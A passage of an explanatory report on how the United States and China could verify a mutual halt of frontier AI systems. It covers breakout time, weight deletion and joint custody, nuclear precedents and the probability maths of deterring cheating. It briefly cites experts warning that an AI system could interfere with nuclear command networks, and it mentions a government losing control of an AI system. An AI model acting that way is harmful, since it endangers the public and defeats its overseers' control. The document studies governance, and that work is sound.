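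Governments could respond to cheating faster if they agreed on the response in advance. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a long pause agreed between the United States and China, is an extreme example. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and each country's chips would need regular "continue" messages from the other. If one side cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centers.

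Forethought, which is broadly sympathetic to the plan, doubts that this would work. A cheat could copy its weights out just before the attack, or secretly disable the shutdown feature in its chips. The honest side might also decide not to attack, expecting to lose its own data centers in return. The danger grows as both countries add chips. Forethought estimates that computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 under Plan A. If the deal then collapsed, a runaway period of AI improving AI would go about 25 times faster, taking about two weeks instead of a year.

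A deal may be more likely to collapse openly than to be undermined by secret cheating. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, rates collapse as a bigger and more neglected risk than covert projects. A state that openly quits doesn't have to hide chips or deceive inspectors, so the only remaining protection is breakout time.

### Making a restart slower

The two sides can lengthen breakout time by removing something a restart needs. The durations in the first three rows are rough judgments that assume the owner has no spare equipment ready.

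| Measure | What it adds to breakout time | Can a verifier confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Almost nothing, but they expose a restart as it begins | Yes, while they work and inspectors have access |
| Removing cables or power equipment | Days to months, depending on the part | Yes, but not that the owner has no spares |
| Moving chips to monitored storage | Weeks, for transport, installation and testing | Yes, for declared chips |
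| Destroying chips | Months or years, depending on the supply of new ones | Yes, for declared chips |
| Deleting weights | The time to train a replacement, if no copy survives | Only for copies the verifier knows about |

A seal adds almost no delay to a restart, since a guard can cut it in a second, so it is useful only in combination with a slower step. If reinstalling the chips takes three weeks and a camera shows the first truck leaving the warehouse, the verifying side has almost all of that time to respond. Without the camera, it might not notice until the data center warms up.

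Stored chips add the most delay if they are far from the data center and the owner can't collect them alone, for example in a neutral country with guards from both sides. But each side would worry that the other might seize the warehouse. They would also have to agree on how many chips each may keep. Under Plan A, countries could hold some chips in "cold storage", out of reach of any attack, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. According to Forethought, that would give the United States 80 percent of the stored computing power and China 8 percent. If the deal ended with all working data centers destroyed, China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth.

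Destroying chips adds more time, though how much depends on whether the owner can buy new ones. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take 12 months, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. An owner that kept its buildings could skip much of that and would mainly have to wait for chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that if countries also dismantled the factories and the rest of the supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Its proposal still lets chips exist, to keep the benefits of today's AI, and accepts a shorter breakout time while relying on strong verification and enforcement.

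None of this affects chips that inspectors never find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the plan's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If that rate held for the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, about 300,000 would stay outside any warehouse and could still run any weights their owners had kept.

### Deleting the weights or locking them up

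Deleting every copy of the model would delay a restart the most, because the owner would have to train it again. That would probably take months even with the original data and methods. But inspectors at one site can vouch only for the disks they examine there, and a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a wallet, so a copy could be hidden elsewhere.

Inspectors could visit every known site and still be unsure that all copies of a system's weights were gone. Suppose a developer lists 20 places where it stored the weights, including cloud companies and backup archives, and inspectors are 95 percent sure of each deletion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 copies are gone is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. This figure doesn't account for copies missing from the list, such as one that an employee or a foreign spy made years earlier.

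Researchers working on making models forget particular data have found the same limit. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a model's owner has edited it in an agreed way, without revealing the weights. The proof doesn't show that the owner erased the earlier version, which the paper treats as out of scope. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) warns that its record of deleting training data from one store doesn't show that backups, caches and other copies are gone.

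A developer may also refuse to destroy weights that cost billions of dollars and might be safe to use one day. Under joint custody, a milder alternative, the developer encrypts the weights and the two governments each hold one of two numbers needed to reconstruct the key. If the key is 37, for example, one government might get a random number such as 58, and the other would get 79. The two numbers add up to 137, and the last two digits are the key. Neither government can learn anything about the key from its own number alone. Real keys are much longer but can be split in the same way.

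Joint custody would prevent either side from unlocking the encrypted copy alone. The two sides could unlock it together to restore the model in an orderly way or to do safety research. Before the developer encrypted the file, inspectors could use their archive of the model's answers to check that the file was genuine.

The main danger at the custody site would be someone copying the model while it is unlocked, but a model that serves no customers hardly needs an outside connection. Sending out a terabyte over a link of 25 kilobits per second would take about ten years, yet the link could still carry nearly 800 tokens of text per second, enough for a small research team.

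Custody does not affect copies made before the developer handed over the weights. Some proposals that Finke cites would instead have countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them could stop the others' AI work by withholding a key. Withholding a key would stop every copy of a model, but only on chips that have the lock. As with the chip licenses described earlier, a rival could also shut down permitted work whenever it liked.

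### Iran and Yongbyon

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to set a breakout time. Officials defined this as the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb. The Obama White House estimated it at two to three months beforehand and at least a year with the deal in place.

To reach a year, the negotiators limited how fast Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could start with. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which 5,060 could enrich. The surplus went into storage monitored by the IAEA. Iran also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. If Iran and the inspectors disagreed about access to a suspicious site, they had up to 24 days to resolve it, less than a tenth of the year.

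Iran's breakout time stayed at a year only while Iran kept to the nuclear deal's limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that breakout time was probably one or two weeks.

*AI Breakout Time*, an essay published shortly before a planned US-Chinese summit in September 2026, applies the same method to AI. It proposes keeping every developer an estimated two to three years or more away from dangerous capabilities, so that the true figure is at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong, as AI progress is hard to predict. The essay suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6, because they would speed up work on their successors. It acknowledges that destroying weights can't set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which it puts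 six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

Working backward from the time that governments need is a sound method for AI too, but the limits that kept Iran a year away from enough enriched uranium for a bomb wouldn't delay the restart of an existing model in the same way. A halted model is already built, like a finished bomb in a sealed store. Halving the number of centrifuges doubles the time needed to enrich the same amount of uranium, but a developer with half as many chips can start the first copy of a model just as soon, even though it can run only half as many copies.

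North Korea's Yongbyon site is the closer parallel, because its reactor had already operated. The IAEA confirmed in July 2007 that North Korea had shut the reactor down. That October, North Korea agreed to disable it, along with the plant that extracted plutonium from its used fuel and the factory that made new fuel. American officials wanted the facilities disabled thoroughly enough that a restart would take about a year. American experts supervised as workers removed equipment and began unloading the fuel. In June 2008, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

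The arrangement began to fail within months. In September 2008, during a dispute over the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, the IAEA removed its seals and cameras from the plutonium plant at North Korea's request. Work on disabling the site resumed in October after the United States took North Korea off the list. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors for good. Eleven days after announcing the expulsion, it said the plutonium plant was running again.

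The reactor took much longer, mainly because North Korea seems to have left it alone for years. In April 2013 the country announced that it would restart the reactor, and less than five months later, from late August, the IAEA saw steam and flowing cooling water in satellite images. Some of the work may have begun before the announcement. North Korea never rebuilt the tower and instead connected the reactor to a different cooling system.

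Demolishing the tower was the most visible step at Yongbyon but not the most important, because North Korea could get more plutonium from fuel it already had, without using the reactor. An AI agreement could have the same weakness. Removing the main transformers from a 1,000 MW campus might keep it from serving the public for months, but the 1,000 chips that the hypothetical company needed for its researchers draw only about 1.4 MW, which a generator on a trailer can supply.

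## How reliable must the evidence be for a reciprocal deal?

Two governments that halt an AI system together can never be certain that no copy is still running somewhere. They have to decide how much doubt to accept, which depends largely on what either government could gain or lose by cheating.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a government would gain G by secretly breaking the halt and would lose L if the other side found out. G might be a lead in research, and L might be sanctions and the collapse of the deal. Both are changes from what the government gets by keeping its promise. If the chance of detection is p, the average result of cheating is:

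(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating doesn't pay if this is negative, which happens when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a cheat who is caught loses 30 (L = 30), deterring a gain of 10 requires a detection chance above 25 percent, and deterring a gain of 100 requires one above 77 percent. With a gain of 100, a cheat who is caught three times out of four still comes out 10 ahead over the four attempts. The table gives the detection chance needed for larger gains and penalties.

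| Gain from undetected cheating | Loss of 30 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 100 | 77% | 50% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 91% | 77% |

A cheat will look for the method the verifier is least likely to catch, so p is the chance of detecting that method. If p is 20 percent, a loss of 30 deters cheating only when the prize is below 7.5.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a deal under which the United States and China would warn each other of large training runs. If a lead in frontier AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country would have no incentive to accept monitoring. Daley finds such a deal most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

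The formula also assumes that a cheater who is caught loses the whole gain. If the cheater keeps a fraction k of it, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to G ÷ ((1 − k) × G + L). With a gain of 100 and a loss of 30, keeping a fifth of the gain raises the threshold from 77 percent to 91 percent. Keeping half raises it to 125 percent, so even certain detection wouldn't deter cheating. Breakout time is therefore very important, because a restarted model may do most of its useful work before anyone responds.

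Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If the verifier would catch 80 percent of violations but governments would act on only half of those, a cheat faces a 40 percent risk of being penalized. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a skeptical account of Cold War arms control, argued that Soviet violations were often militarily significant and that the prospect of detection had not deterred them. Its leading example was the SS-25 missile, which the United States knew about, so better sensors would not have solved that problem.

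Governments could instead raise the penalty. Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's data centers. If that raised the penalty L from 30 to 300, the threshold for a prize of 100 would fall from 77 to 25 percent. But the threat works only if a would-be cheater expects the other side to carry it out, which Forethought doubts.

### What an alarm or a silence means

The verifier sees only whether an alarm has gone off, and must judge from that how likely it is that the other side is cheating.

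Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other party is cheating. It has a check that detects 70 percent of violations and wrongly flags an honest party 10 percent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 200 parties would be cheating and 800 would be honest. The check would catch 140 of the cheats and miss 60. It would also wrongly flag 80 of the honest parties and not flag the other 720.

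If a rival cheats in 200 of 1,000 cases, and monitoring raises an alarm in 140 of those and in 80 of the 800 others, an alarm raises the probability of cheating from 20 to about 64 percent. More than a third of the alarms are still false. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 8 percent, because 60 of the 780 cases without one involve cheating.

A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's:

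| Results of the two checks | Chance that the other side is cheating |
|---|---|
| Both silent | 3% |
| One alarm, one silence | 37% |
| Two alarms | 92% |

The second check adds nothing if one deception defeats both. A power sensor and a network tap in the same building will both detect nothing if the owner has moved the model to another building. In that case the chance of cheating remains 8 percent, however many instruments the verifier adds to the first building.

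The result also depends on the initial suspicion. A government that initially puts the chance of cheating at 60 percent would still put it at 33 percent after one check that finds no violation, and at 14 percent after two. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the halt was real even if they accepted all the same measurements.

### Six layers of verification

The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose are meant to provide this kind of independent evidence:

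1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps on the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent and argue that any one of them could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. If each of the six layers caught 70 percent of violations and their errors were entirely independent, a violation would escape all of them about once in 1,400 attempts. Starting from a 20 percent probability of cheating, with the same false-alarm rate as before, that probability would fall to about 0.03 percent if no layer raised an alarm.

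A weakness shared by all the layers removes most of that benefit. Suppose one cheater in ten can deceive every layer, for example by using a small hidden site with a loyal staff. If all six layers found nothing, the chance of cheating would still be about 4.5 percent, which is higher than the 3 percent that would remain after two truly independent checks found nothing.

Some of the proposed layers share weaknesses. Devices attached to known chips can't record what happens on unknown ones, and whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on the loyalty of the same employees. National intelligence has the best chance of finding a site that the other layers miss, but its effectiveness is also uncertain.

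Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, so a halt agreed today would rest mainly on human sources, inspectors and satellites.

More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent layers has a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm about an honest party, the chance that at least one will do so is 47 percent. An alarm from only one of the six would therefore be weak evidence. The chance of cheating would be below 1 percent, compared with 64 percent if there were only one check and it raised an alarm. But if one deception could have kept the other five layers from raising alarms, the verifier should give the absence of those alarms almost no weight.

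### Acting on an unclear result

A government can respond to an alarm by ordering another inspection instead of ignoring it or ending the deal. Suppose that ignoring a real violation or wrongly ending an honest deal would each mean a loss of 50, and an extra inspection a loss of 2. If the government could only ignore the alarm or end the deal, it should end the deal only if cheating is more likely than not. But if an inspection would settle the question, it is worth ordering once the chance of cheating exceeds 2 ÷ 50, or 4 percent. One alarm and one silence put the chance at 37 percent, which would justify the inspection but not ending the deal.

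Unclear results are best dealt with before they occur. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who assumes chips run very efficiently will overestimate how much work they did, so an honest owner may be unable to account for all of the estimated work. They suggest assuming the best efficiency achievable in practice and helping the owner reach it, possibly with payment for the trouble.

They also think that a verifier could make reruns of inference match exactly. They identify six obstacles. One is that adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, which wouldn't happen if the model used whole-number arithmetic. Processing the same requests in the same groups would remove another. If exact reruns work, an honest operator would rarely fail a check, so the verifier could treat a mismatch much more seriously.

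When doubt remains, people may have to look at the evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a neutral data center that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. Automated programs would examine the sensitive records there first. If they found a problem, human assessors could see selected parts of the data and report only whether those parts complied with the agreement. The assessors might signal the answer with a flag that both sides could see from far outside the building.

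Assessors can't erase a secret from memory as a computer can, so Harack and colleagues consider barring them from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues doubt this would be workable in most situations, but would keep it available for a dispute that could otherwise end an important agreement.

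A chip that stops responding may simply have broken, since AI chips often fail. A late request for a new operating license could therefore prompt a physical inspection without counting as proof of tampering.

Penalties can increase in steps too. Daley proposes that the two sides agree in advance what counts as a significant breach, with responses such as more inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. Harack and colleagues mention a more speculative option, in which each side could slightly lower the other's permitted computing power until the dispute ended. Small penalties are easier to carry out than a threat to destroy data centers, but they deter cheating only when there is little to gain from it.

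The two sides also need somewhere to raise complaints. The United States and the Soviet Union had a Standing Consultative Commission for this purpose. The Heritage Foundation listed the belief that it would promote compliance as one of the period's false assumptions. Such a body can clear up false alarms between governments that want the deal to survive, but it can't stop a government that is determined to cheat.

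### Adequate and perfect verification

Harack and colleagues point out that no arms control agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. Governments have accepted a lower standard. One argument for ratifying the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, was that the United States could detect any "militarily significant noncompliance in time for us to respond appropriately". Under that standard, the verifier may miss violations too small to matter, as long as it detects large ones early enough to respond.

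To apply this to an AI halt, the two sides must decide what size of violation is too small to matter, which depends on what they fear from the AI system. Harack and colleagues pose a similar question about a verification system that checks 80 percent of a country's chips with complete certainty and the rest not at all. Whether that is good enough depends on the political reasons for the agreement.

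Technical experts can't decide alone how reliable the evidence must be. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismic instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley argues that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

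Opponents of a test ban also had a real technical objection, which was that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so critics could choose the ones that made cheating look easiest. Daley expects the same tactic in AI, where opponents of a deal could present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

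More inspection may not satisfy a deal's domestic critics. Daley describes a loop in which a country limits access because it fears spying, its rival becomes less certain of compliance, and critics in the rival country then demand more access. AI could make this worse, because a better program for detecting violations can also extract more secrets from the same data. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Daley therefore wants designers to measure what each method reveals beyond the answer it is supposed to give.

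*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), written by nuclear specialists to advise AI researchers, distinguishes two verification traditions that those researchers often mix together. IAEA inspectors check whether a country is diverting material from its civilian nuclear program. Arms control verification helps states judge whether their rivals are keeping to an agreed limit, and its methods range from the intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty to a worldwide network of remote sensors that detect nuclear tests. A reciprocal halt belongs mainly to the arms control tradition, although governments might use something like IAEA inspections to check their own companies.

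Panda and McKeon argue that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology has. They advise against worst-case thinking, which in the earlier calculation would mean starting with a suspicion so high that no realistic evidence could lower it enough. They also stress definitions and recommend doing the technical work before a political opportunity arises.

Definitions matter at least as much for AI as for missiles. Inspectors can't check a statement as vague as "We have switched the model off." They would know what to look for if the pledge were "No declared chip will load this model or a retrained version of it before 1 June, except 100 chips for safety tests," though the two sides would still have to define a retrained version.

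The INF Treaty also shows why inspections must continue. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they x-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors checked an American plant in Utah. The INF Treaty's own inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two countries had eliminated the missiles it covered, but a later treaty, START, extended the monitoring in Russia.

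The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the end of inspections left the INF Treaty vulnerable to violation. The United States later accused Russia of violating the treaty and withdrew in August 2019. A country that has destroyed its missiles must build new ones before it can cheat, whereas a developer may be able to reload a halted model in minutes. Inspections of an AI halt would therefore have to last as long as the halt.

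In some ways, those treaties were easier to negotiate than an AI deal would be now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers", but that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be possible.

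Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends starting with an incomplete verification system and making sure governments can quickly close its gaps later. Such preparation can take a long time. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of joint testing, which could begin unofficially.

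### Would a deal hold?

People who study AI agreements disagree partly about when verification tools will be ready. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. That effort would have to include installing specialized verification hardware in data centers and building a jointly checked facility for analyzing secret data. Their estimate allows for some difficult conditions, including large models trained across many small sites and military use of AI.

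*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by MIRI researchers, is more optimistic about acting now, describing its plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though it acknowledges that they lack the political will. The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because the draft treaty mainly limits training and research and lets people keep using current AI. Its chip monitoring would help with a halt in use, but inspectors would not routinely have to prove that a particular existing model was off.

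AI 2040 proposes verifying inference first and training later. This plan starts closer to what a selective halt requires, but it would stop all training on the monitored chips during the first stage.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team of Chinese and Western researchers, are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in November. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check, and consider three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. They also want research on verification that both countries can trust, which would address the fear that one side's tools contain a backdoor.

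A deeper disagreement is about G, the gain from undetected cheating. MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it. If both governments believed this, they would expect to lose by secretly developing it even if they were never caught, so G would be negative. If one government instead expected a lasting military advantage, G could be enormous. The same inspection system might be more than adequate in the first case and useless in the second. Neither government can directly observe what the other believes.

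A government would probably gain less by cheating on a deal to halt an existing model, because the model's abilities are already known and a rival may have something similar. But a government that fears its rival will secretly use a halted model has some idea of what it could gain by doing the same.

Two rivals could verify each other's halts well and still abandon the deal because a third country was catching up. The draft treaty estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without worldwide enforcement, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

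Some observers doubt that rivals would reach a verified halt. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was skeptical before the two leaders met but didn't rule out a deal. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest and pragmatic.

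Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. This is consistent with the history of arms control, but a brake deters cheating only if someone can apply it before the cheater has gained most of the benefit.

### Chinese responses

China's official reply to the September calls for a slowdown was hostile, but other Chinese responses were more open. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two governments had agreed to continue talks on AI safety and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Three days later, the state-owned newspaper China Daily ran the headline *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

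Both sides give up much less under a notification system than under a halt, since neither has to stop anything or admit inspectors, but the system could still help during a halt. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a warning from US and Chinese experts that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. A government that had lost control of an AI system could notify its rival and say that it was shutting the system down. The rival would then want evidence that the shutdown had worked.

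Some Chinese researchers favor the kind of evidence a verifier would need. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model a system ran and what it did, and says that developers should not be the only ones to hold them. Dong adds that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights. The article, on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, is about the safety of released models, but a record of which model ran is also central to verifying a selective halt. According to another article from the center, Chinese and American views on the importance of AI safety are beginning to converge.

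These are mostly the views of experts, and none commits Beijing to inspections. But they suggest that China's objection to the September plan may have been as much about its terms as about verification. Under the plan, Washington would keep powerful chips from China, so Beijing could expect to remain behind even if both sides fully complied. Better evidence of an American halt would not make those terms more attractive.
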